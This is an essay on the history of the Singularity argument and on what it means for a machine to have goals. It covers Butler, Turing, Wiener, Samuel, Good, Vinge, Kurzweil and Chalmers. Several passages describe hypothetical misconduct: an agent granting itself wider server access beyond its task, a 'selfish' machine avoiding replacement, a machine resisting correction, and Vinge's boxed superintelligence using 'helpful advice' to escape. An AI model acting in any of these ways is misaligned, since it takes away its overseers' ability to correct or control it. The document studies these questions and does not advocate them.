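# The Singularity argument and the fear of machines with goals of their own

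## What the argument says, and three meanings of a machine having its own goals

The technological singularity ("the Singularity") is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens to them. In most accounts it results from an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones, as the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Writers use the word differently. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses it only for the explosion itself, whether or not any quantity becomes infinite. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found three elements in every careful account: superintelligence (intellect far beyond the human level), acceleration, and a break in human history.

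None of that is a danger yet. An intelligence explosion could bring cures for every known disease, and it takes further steps to get from very clever machines to machines that harm people. With those steps written in, the argument has five premises:

1. Machines will come to design machines better than people do.
2. Each improvement speeds the next.
3. The resulting systems steer towards outcomes.
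4. Those outcomes differ from what people want.
5. People cannot then correct the systems.

Premises 1 and 2 concern only intelligence, and Chalmers's case for superintelligence likewise has no premise about goals. He argues that there will be AI at the human level, then AI above it, then AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. He defines "intelligence" solely by a system's outputs, so that doubts about its inner life cannot block the conclusion. Goals enter his argument only because a machine able to design its successor might have no inclination to do so. He counts disinclination among the possible "defeaters" that could stop the process, along with disasters and deliberate prevention. The neuroscientist Ed Boyden gave motivation more weight in *MIT Technology Review* (2009). He thought that intelligence without the will to push on against obstacles changes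 little in the world, and that the feedback loop might "quickly sputter out". The argument does leave this gap, but people can supply the motive themselves, as when a company orders its machines to build better machines.

Premises 3 and 4 concern goals, and a person can hold either pair without the other. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, note that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a Singularity and looks forward to it. It is just as consistent to worry about machines' goals without expecting an intelligence explosion, since a program of modest ability that runs a power grid could pursue the wrong outcome. Müller and Cannon think that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage without superintelligence. They also doubt that the two halves of the argument fit together, because "intelligence" may change its meaning between them,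 from general, human-like understanding to mere skill at reaching a given goal. Premise 5 depends on both halves, since people can usually switch off a weak system whatever it is doing, and have no need to switch off a strong one that does what they want.

The list does not include hatred. Eden reports that nearly all serious accounts attribute the danger to a machine's indifference to people who are in the way of its goals, and that they reject the robot uprising seen in films.

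### Three things "eager" could mean

To call a machine eager to take over is to say something about its goals, but it is not obvious what. Robin K. Hill, on the *Communications of the ACM* blog (2022), complained of a similar muddle in talk of AI "going rogue", which can mean that a machine turns on humanity or merely that it does something bad which its programmers failed to foresee. "Eager" is a plain word and covers at least these:

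- **Felt desire.** Something matters to the machine, as food matters to a hungry animal.
- **Initiative.** The machine starts on projects that nobody asked for.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** The machine steers towards an outcome and finds ways round obstacles, whether or not it feels anything.

A person who wants lunch usually shows all of them at once, which is why one word does for people. Machines pull them apart.

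| | Felt desire | Initiative | Goal-directed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No reason to suspect it | None | Barely: one outcome, one means |
| Chess program | No reason to suspect it | None | Strong, but only on the board |
| Chatbot waiting for a prompt | Disputed | None while it waits | Within a reply |
| AI agent on a long task | Disputed | The hard case | Strong, against many kinds of obstacle |

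The thermostat scores so low on goal-directed behaviour because a single mechanism explains everything it does. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a useful test of whether talk of wanting adds anything. An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sights and smells, and no single piece of physiology explains them all. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. Saying that the animal wants food therefore adds something, while saying that a thermostat "wants" the room at 65 degrees only redescribes a switch.

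A chess program does much better, since it can respond to nearly anything an opponent tries. But it deals only with moves on the board and never proposes a game. As Müller and Cannon observe, it has no information even about what the pieces look like, let alone about the plug in the wall.

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot (a language model that runs when someone sends it a message) wants anything, because it can talk. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) remarked that language lets us credit others with many more desires than we otherwise could. Nobody could guess from silent behaviour, for example, that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of white Burgundy. A person's unforced statement of this sort is the best evidence there is, but the same statement is much poorer evidence when it comes from a program that has learned to continue human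 writing. Human writing is full of people saying what they want, so the program would produce such sentences whether or not anything mattered to it.

An AI agent is a system that takes many steps with tools to complete a task. An agent asked to repair a booking website might read the code, try a repair, run a test, see the test fail and look for the fault somewhere else. That is goal-directed behaviour by any reasonable standard. Initiative is harder to judge. Opening the manual without being told to is plainly part of the job, but redesigning the company's prices would be the agent's own project. The agent might also give itself wider access to the server to make the repair go faster. This case falls between the other two because nobody asked for the wider access, but it serves the task they did ask for.

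The five premises require only goal-directed behaviour. If a machine felt desire, that would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it, but a machine that felt nothing would do the same harm if it steered towards the same outcome. Initiative makes the danger worse but is not necessary for it, since a task that somebody assigned can also go wrong.

### The intentional stance, and a robot that shoots at blue

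*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) suggests a way to tell whether a system has a goal in this behavioural sense, using the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict the computer's next move by tracing the physics of the machine, which Dennett calls the physical stance. The player could also assume that the machine works as its makers designed it and follow the program. Dennett calls this the design stance, and people use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for either method, even for their designers. The player's best hope was to ask which move would be most rational, given the aim of winning and the information the machine had.

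This is the intentional stance, which Dennett later set out as a procedure. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

An obvious worry is that the method can be applied to anything. Dennett raised it himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But everyone knew that already, so the description adds nothing, whereas with a chess computer the method may be the only way to predict its moves.

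Dennett's view shifted on whether the computer *really* has desires. In 1971 he held that his definition did not say so, only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer lets people explain and predict what it does, and he set consciousness aside. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. His reason was that the stance picks out something objective. In his example, Martians can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they do not see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. On this view, a goal is a pattern of that kind, in which many possible routes lead to the same result.

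Having a goal in this sense also comes in degrees. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little makes its states about heat in particular. Suppose it could also detect shivering occupants, had some geographical information, and had to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With enough additions like these, it would fit no task except heating rooms. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat an AI system as an agent, rather than arguing over whether it "is" one. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had already warned in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers (1979)* that words like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories and lose it when someone demands a definition for every conceivable case.

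But an approximate theory can mislead. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2011), shows how with a thought experiment. A robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and measures the colour of what it sees. It fires a laser wherever the blue passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot is trying to eliminate blue things from the world.

In a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram, the robot fires through the hologram on every visit and leaves the projector alone. If someone fits it with a lens that inverts colours, it shoots at yellow things instead. It doesn't try to stop the person fitting the lens, or correct for the lens afterwards. Alexander then imagines adding a side module with human-level intelligence and teaching it all about holograms. The robot behaves exactly as before, because the code that fires the laser doesn't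 use that knowledge. He calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Any goal of destroying blue things belonged to the people who built the robot.

In a world without projectors or trick lenses, the intentional stance predicts this robot's behaviour very well. Successful prediction in ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of a goal, and the informative tests are those that block the usual route to the outcome. Even these tests can be inconclusive. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai imagined a second robot that behaves identically and does have a goal, but pictures the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that its laser will turn a blue cell some other colour. It too would keep shooting at the hologram. The two robots might behave differently only if somebody gave both a better picture of the world. The one with a goal could then target the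 projector, while Alexander's would keep shooting at the hologram.

This matters for premise 5. Alexander's robot is dangerous to anyone in a blue coat, but it is easy to correct because it does nothing to protect its way of working. A system would resist correction only if it treated the lens as an obstacle.

### What a goal is made of, and where it comes from

A system might treat the lens as an obstacle even if nobody told it to value its eyesight. The usual explanation separates final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives examples of final goals that a machine might have but no human would, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimal places of pi forever. A machine calculating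 pi doesn't value computer memory for its own sake, but memory helps it calculate, so memory becomes an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

Pursuing an instrumental goal can look like eagerness without any felt desire. Bostrom therefore objects to the word "drive," which suggests a tug that the will may or may not resist. He points out that most people file tax returns every year, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

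To make "pursues" exact, theorists use a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its number:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

In this theory, a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a chess program values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. A cautious move offers a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of a draw, so its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A risky move wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses, so its expected utility is 0.6. The program plays the cautious move. Now suppose it needs a win to take the tournament, so a draw is worth 0. The cautious move's expected utility falls to 0.5 while the risky move's stays at 0.6, and the program plays the risky move. The change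 of goal leaves its estimates of the chances, and therefore its skill, unchanged. Müller and Cannon stress that in this framework the utility function comes from outside the system and stays fixed however good the system gets at maximising it.

The numbers in a utility function don't imply that the system has feelings. Being able to write down a utility function for a system also doesn't show that the system uses one. For example, a function that gives the highest score to standing still describes Dennett's lectern perfectly. Alexander likewise objects that a formula with enough exceptions for holograms and lenses would match his robot's behaviour but explain nothing.

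A programmer wrote the values into the chess program, and Hill says that goals in general are "of course, programmed in advance". That is true of a chess program with a hand-written scoring rule, and of the booking-site agent to the extent that a person typed in its task. It is less clearly true of what a system picks up in training. In reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when reward follows it, people choose the reward but do not write the behaviour. For example, a program might earn reward whenever it gets out of a maze, in mazes where the exit is always a green door. Its trainers meant it to learn to leave, but it may have learned to go to green things, and nobody can tell which by watching as long as every exit is green. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* therefore likens work with language models more to studying a developing organism or bringing up a child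 than to building a tool whose use people understand beforehand.

The origin of a goal changes what can go wrong with it. If people state an assigned goal badly, they can rewrite the instruction. A goal that arose in training can differ from what people want even if they stated everything well, and they have no text to correct. They have to infer the goal from the machine's behaviour, and so face the same difficulty as someone who only watches the blue-shooting robot at work.

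## From Butler to Good, 1863 to 1965: does a machine have a will?

The dispute begins with machines that come to rule people without any ambition to do so. Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. In 1862, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he published a dialogue about it in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*. The following June, the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), signed "Cellarius". In it, Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man as master of the earth, and answered that people were already building it.

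Butler adapted the mechanism from Darwin's natural selection, with usefulness to people determining which machines survive. His example is the watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Buyers only want a handier timepiece, but their choices improve the machines even though none of them intends to create a successor to the human race.

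Butler's future machines have minds of a sort, in "perpetual calm" and free of avarice, jealousy and ambition. They gain power because more people every day spend their lives tending them. He doesn't expect them to kill anyone. People will live as horses and dogs do now, fairly well treated, because the machines will need them to make repairs and build new machines. That need might end if machines could reproduce by themselves, and Butler thinks people would work towards this of their own accord, because they have an interest in machines that make machines.

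The letter is partly a joke (a footnote discusses the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe), and it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. That doesn't follow, because people couldn't give up wheat either, and wheat does not govern them. But he had found a way for premise 5 (that people cannot correct the systems) to come true without any resistance from the machines, since people may be unable to switch off something they can't do without.

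Butler developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country that has destroyed its advanced machines and reads the treatise that persuaded it to do so. The treatise answers the objection that machines cannot breed by comparing them to red clover, which cannot breed without the bumblebee. Nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system, and people may play the bee's role for machines. Neither the bee nor the clover plans this. Butler wasn't committed to the gloomy reading. In another letter to *The Press*, in 1865, he had treated machines as extensions of the human body that would help people to evolve.

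### Turing and the off switch

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, took up Butler's idea once computers existed. In a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, which the Turing Digital Archive lists as *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (c. 1951), he asked his listeners to suppose that thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

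Turing's "therefore" leaves out a step. Long life and good conversation are reasons to expect machines to become very clever, but they don't explain why clever machines would run things, and Turing doesn't say the machines would want to. Perhaps he mentioned *Erewhon* to fill the gap, with people handing over control because they had come to rely on the machines.

Turing was less definite in a BBC talk that May. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, we would feel humbled as a species, much as we would if the pig or the rat overtook us. He put the danger within the next thousand years, if it came at all. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed these passages in 2004 as comic-strip stuff. They are playful, and Turing was partly targeting intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.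 But he had made much the same argument every year since 1947, which suggests he had a serious point.

### Wiener's warning in *Science*, 1960

Turning off the power at a strategic moment requires knowing when the moment has come. This was one of the main points of Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People who believed this tended to conclude that they could always interfere with a machine, and so they laughed at Butler.

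Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, adds them up for each possible play, and picks the play with the highest total. A human opponent soon finds it rigid. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the won games, and plays on with those.

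Suppose a program counts 3 points for each piece it is ahead and 1 point for each move open to it. A capture that wins one piece but closes off four moves scores 3 − 4 = −1. A quiet play that opens one more move scores 1, so the program chooses the quiet play. Now suppose the program reviews old games and raises the value of a piece to 6. The capture now scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the quiet play still scores 1, so the program chooses the capture. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but never chose the number 6, and might have thought it a mistake.

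According to Wiener, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. But he noted that the programs could weigh only a fixed list of factors and were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout. He considered chess machines only fair amateurs, and expected that the brain would still do better than the machine at some level for a long time.

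Beating the programmer is also a modest standard, since a programmer need not be a strong player. The checkers program later gained a reputation its play did not deserve. It won a single, much publicised game against Robert Nealey in 1962, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes how later accounts exaggerated the achievement. But Wiener needed only to show that a program can find good moves its author would not have found, because this means a person can write a program without knowing what it will do.

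Wiener granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but he warned that the machine may finish its task long before they do, and their criticism would then come too late to help. He compared the people in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles are sound but the brain no longer receives signals about the body's position. The patient can move but falls over. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not realize until too late that it should be used.

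In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener's industrial example is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the machinery is neither fast nor intelligent, as long as news of the market reaches the owner slowly and the programmed goal is not quite what he wanted.

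A third example is nuclear war. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would help decide when to push the button. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably kill everyone. It would have to learn from war games, which have rules for scoring a victory. If those rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) shows why this did not seem far-fetched. With bombers, a president had two or three hours before the point of no return, but with missiles he had only a few minutes to decide and could not call them back.

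Wiener's general rule was that anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one "we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Each of these machines does exactly what somebody set it to do. They all show goal-directed behaviour, and none needs felt desire or a project of its own to do so.

Wiener made one argument of a different kind, that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A slaveholder wants a slave to be subservient but also intelligent enough to be useful. Wiener imagined clever Greek slaves managing their duller Roman masters, and said that as machines operated at a higher level, they came closer to the dominance Butler foresaw. This argument is much weaker than the one about the bottle factory. A Greek philosopher in a Roman house had wishes before he was enslaved, and his intelligence helped him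 act on them. Wiener gives no reason to think that a machine has wishes or anything like them.

### Samuel's reply: nothing comes out that has not been put in

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the checkers program, disagreed with nearly all of this in a reply published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". He added that, barring the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, which is almost word for word the belief Wiener had attacked.

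Samuel then claimed, more carefully, that the intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". In checkers, the programmer intends the program to win. If the program comes to favor freedom of movement, that is a subsidiary intention, derived by Samuel's procedure to serve his aim. He said that anyone who disagrees must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

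Samuel was talking about where a machine's intentions come from, while Wiener's main worry was whether people can foresee them and catch the bad ones in time. Samuel could trace every weight in his program back to rules he had written and still lose the game. Likewise, the factory's drive to fill the warehouse derives from its owner's instruction, and the war machine's fatal policy derives from rules that some official approved. If "derived" intentions can include those, Samuel has accepted everything Wiener's warning requires.

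The word "derived" is also misleading. It suggests that a subsidiary intention serves the purpose of the original, as booking a taxi serves the purpose of catching a train. Samuel's rules guarantee only that the program will adopt whatever weights best fit its record of games. If a checkers program has played only one opponent, who always neglects the left side of his board, it will learn to attack on the left. That intention follows from the programmer's rules without any malfunction, but it will lose games against anybody else. As with the green door in the maze, the procedure works but produces an aim other than its author's.

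Samuel's reply works better against other parts of Wiener's article. It answers the argument from slavery, since a machine whose aims all come from its programmer has no prior wishes that could conflict with its master's. It also bears on the folktales, though Wiener had mixed different kinds together rather freely. The enchanted broom only carries water, as it was told to, while the genie in the *Arabian Nights* has vowed to kill the fisherman who lets him out, and so certainly has a will. In 1964 Burck opened a *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster together, as though they were one fear. Samuel gave a good reason not to expect a machine like the monster, but he did not address the danger of one like the broom.

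His final dilemma, that we must believe either in magic or in a mechanical human will, would not have troubled Wiener. Hong explains that cybernetics recognised no essential difference between a person's intentional movement and a torpedo following its target, because both steer by feedback. One can accept that and still think people have wills. Human intentions also have causes, such as genes, upbringing and recent events, yet few people conclude that they have no intentions of their own. So an outside source for a machine's intentions doesn't by itself show that they aren't the machine's own.

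Samuel and Wiener agreed more than either admitted. Neither claimed that the checkers program wanted anything, and both held that people supply a machine's purpose. They disagreed about how much safety that brings. Samuel thought it was enough, and in 1962 he wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Wiener saw a danger in it because people are bad at saying what they want. His argument was the stronger one, and it also applies to the later writers who answered that goals are always programmed.

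Samuel had not changed his mind by March 1981, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on an older paper of Wiener's, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Samuel (1981) called the older paper level-headed and contrasted it with the *Science* article's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and the computer had been a great benefit. In one draft, he added that people who followed Wiener's later view were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

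In his comments, Samuel quoted with approval Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that machines do not threaten people through any will or purpose of their own, and that the danger is only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel judged this "still valid" and presented Wiener's 1960 article as a lapse from it. But a factory that bankrupts its owner by making too many bottles is a material embodiment of human stupidity. Wiener still held his earlier view, but he had become much more worried about how much harm such stupidity could do. Samuel himself gave a reason for worry when he remarked that computers had a million-fold speed advantage over the brain.

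### Good's explosion, and the condition attached to it

While Wiener and Samuel argued about machines that play games, I. J. Good was thinking about machines that design machines. *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* reproduces an earlier text that came close to his idea. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of cybernetics, described a machine that gathers parts, builds a copy of itself, installs its own program in the copy and releases it. Because such a machine could learn, it could also make others better adapted to their surroundings, so the machines would adapt as species do. Good added that these improvements might lead to further improvements.

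*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good's research lecture for Samuel's employer, IBM, is dated June 1959. In it, Good reasoned that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result, he thought, might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He concluded that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

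Good's lecture came only a few months before the talk that Wiener turned into his article. The two men agree about the remedy, since in both cases people supply the machine's purpose and the outcome depends on whether it is the right one. But a mistake is more serious in Good's case. The owner of the bottle factory can go bankrupt and start again with a better instruction, while someone who gives the wrong aim to the machine that designs all later machines may get no second chance.

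Good (1962) remarked that a "selfish" machine might not wish to design a much better machine, because the better machine would replace it. This could stop the intelligence explosion at the first step. Good proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, which a selfish machine might be expected to want. He also thought it desirable that there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. But a selfish machine that improved itself would be hard for the United Nations to control.

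The version that everyone quotes comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks that Good had begun giving in October 1962. The argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
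4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 follows from the first two almost by definition. But the definition is very demanding, and Good's conclusion is only as likely as a machine that meets it. Step 4 is much less secure, because Good moves from what the machine *could* do to what *would* happen. The selfish machine of 1962 shows that the first doesn't always lead to the second. Chalmers later allowed for the same gap. If people bridge it by giving the machine an order, the explosion depends on the machine's obedience as well as its intelligence. Step 4 also assumes that each better machine can find a further improvement without the work becoming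 too hard, which later writers tried to settle with arithmetic.

An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage behind step 5 almost always leave out the condition about docility. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, ends the quotation with a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make". Without the condition, the sentence reads as a promise of endless leisure. The article also restores Good's neglected opening sentence, in which he says that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. So in 1965 Good thought that people needed the machine to survive and that its benefits depended on its letting them control it.

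Good's condition is strange because it has people ask the machine how to control it, instead of working that out before they build it. This demands less than perfect obedience, since the machine need only answer one question honestly. But people would have to judge the answer from a machine that, by definition, far surpasses them at every intellectual task, including finding flaws in plans for controlling machines. Its advice is worthless if it is not docile, and if people can already tell that it is docile, they have solved much of the problem they meant to ask about. Wiener would have doubted that a machine could be both so intelligent and docile, given what he thought about intelligent slaves.

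Good's argument doesn't require machines to have a will, although words like "selfish" and "docile", which usually describe people and animals, suggest that he believed they could have one. For his argument, a machine is selfish if it avoids being replaced, and docile if it answers truthfully and accepts correction. In 1959 he had recommended a different safeguard, which was to give the machine the aim of serving human beings. Such a machine might refuse an order that it judged bad for them, including an order to shut down. A merely docile machine would keep filling the warehouse with bottles until its owner thought to tell it to stop.

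## The Singularity argument, 1983 to 2013: how machines might keep improving themselves

Good had described the intelligence explosion, but the name "Singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalled first using the term on a panel in 1982. He first used it in print in January 1983, in *Omni* magazine, where he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole.

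Vinge's 1983 piece is mostly about prediction. He thought the prospect of a singularity already troubled science-fiction writers, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge took him to mean that ordinary technical progress would become too fast to follow. Vinge himself expected a singularity because the inventors would no longer be human.

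Ten years later, Vinge (1993) added a date and a mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that closes in about four years. In his account, animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests every change on real animals. People can ask "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would speed up progress again, and could use some of that progress to build more intelligent machines.

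### A machine that is nobody's tool

Unlike most people who quote Good, Vinge included the condition about docility. But he thought Good had left out the disturbing part. He said the machine Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

This comparison has the same weakness as Wiener's story of the clever Greek slaves. Evolution gave people purposes of their own, and Vinge doesn't explain where a machine would get any.

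His argument about confinement also leaves the machine's motive unexplained. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge asks us to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. A year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time, so the prisoner has plenty of time to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. I. J. Good's oracle could presumably do at least as well. But the prisoner's motive comes from the reader, since anyone who imagines being locked in a house already wants to get out.

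Vinge's argument about competition is better. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, so people in competition would favour the more dangerous models. He argued similarly that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning the technology only ensures that someone else develops it first. This is Butler's mechanism with rival firms and armies in place of people buying watches, and it works even if the machines have no wishes. Vinge overstates the case against a ban, since competition makes one hard to keep but not impossible. Chalmers says more cautiously that it is not obvious prevention could succeed indefinitely.

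### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil reached a wide audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His version of the argument rests on the acceleration of technology as a whole, especially the steady growth in computing power per dollar, and he expects people to merge with their machines rather than be left behind. Chalmers notes that Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, based on estimates of when engineers could emulate an entire brain. Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists considered these estimates too optimistic.

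A trend like this differs from an intelligence explosion. The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes an exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem with Kurzweil in person. Kurzweil had a graph on which a thousand-dollar computer first equals a human brain, then becomes a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times. Yudkowsky asked why all three events followed the same historical trend. If machines a billion times as powerful as a brain were designing the chips, one would expect the line to steepen sharply, unless the extra power did little to improve chip design.

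Vinge thought that "intelligence amplification", his name for improving people and computers together, was probably easier to achieve than pure AI, and he suggested letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Merging also changes the question about goals, because a superhuman intelligence that is a person with added hardware starts out with that person's goals. Chalmers finds this somewhat reassuring, since human values are imperfect in ways we understand well. But he doubts that the merger would last, because biological tissue limits how fast a brain can work. He expects systems with a brain at their core to fall behind systems without one. If he is right, merging only postpones the question of what machines will pursue.

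### Chalmers's three premises

Vinge and Kurzweil had left it hard for critics to say exactly which step of the argument fails. Chalmers's 2010 paper made this much easier by defending each step separately. He calls the step to human-level AI the equivalence premise, the step beyond it the extension premise, and the step far beyond it the amplification premise. Each is meant to hold "absent defeaters", that is, unless something prevents it. He puts the first step within centuries and each of the others "soon after", which means within decades. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

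Chalmers offers two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which opens a journal's collection of replies to Chalmers, reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejected the emulation argument because she held that the brain does not compute. Her objection would count against attempts to copy the brain, but Chalmers defines intelligence by outputs, which leaves room for machines that work in some other way.

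Whether people can extend human-level AI into something more intelligent depends on how they make it. Sexual reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more exactly doesn't help either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. But people can usually improve a program or a learning procedure, and Chalmers expects human-level AI to come from such a method or to lead to one soon afterwards. Awret reports that the AI researcher Drew McDermott disagreed, partly because hardware breakthroughs come in unpredictable jumps.

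The amplification premise is Good's earlier claim that a better designer can make a better design. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. But if the gains halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than those people.

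Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail into three kinds of obstacle:

- **Structural obstacles.** Intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, people may be unable to take the first step, or returns may diminish as in the 21% case.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that feeds on itself may not bring others with it. A machine might become a superb programmer without getting any better at waging war or making peace.
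- **Manifestation obstacles.** Machines could have the ability and not use it. These are the defeaters, and they include a shortage of resources.

He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. But he thinks motivation is the most likely thing to stop an explosion, either because people decide against it or because the machines are disinclined to make successors.

### The arithmetic of faster and faster redesigns

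Chalmers distinguishes intelligence from speed, since a machine could become faster without becoming more intelligent. The calculation is simplest for speed. In a 1996 article that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once computers do the work, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, and the infinite series takes four years in total.

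In general, let the first redesign take T months and each later one take q times as long as the one before. When q is below 1, the total time is

T + qT + q²T + … = T/(1 − q)

In Yudkowsky's case, T is 24 months and q is 0.5, so the total is 48 months. If q is 0.9, the total is 240 months, or twenty years. If q is 1 or more, the series has no finite total.

| q, with T = 24 | First ten redesigns | All redesigns |
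|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under 48 months | 48 months |
| 0.9 | 156 months | 240 months |
| 1 | 240 months | No limit |
| 1.33 | About 1,200 months | No limit |

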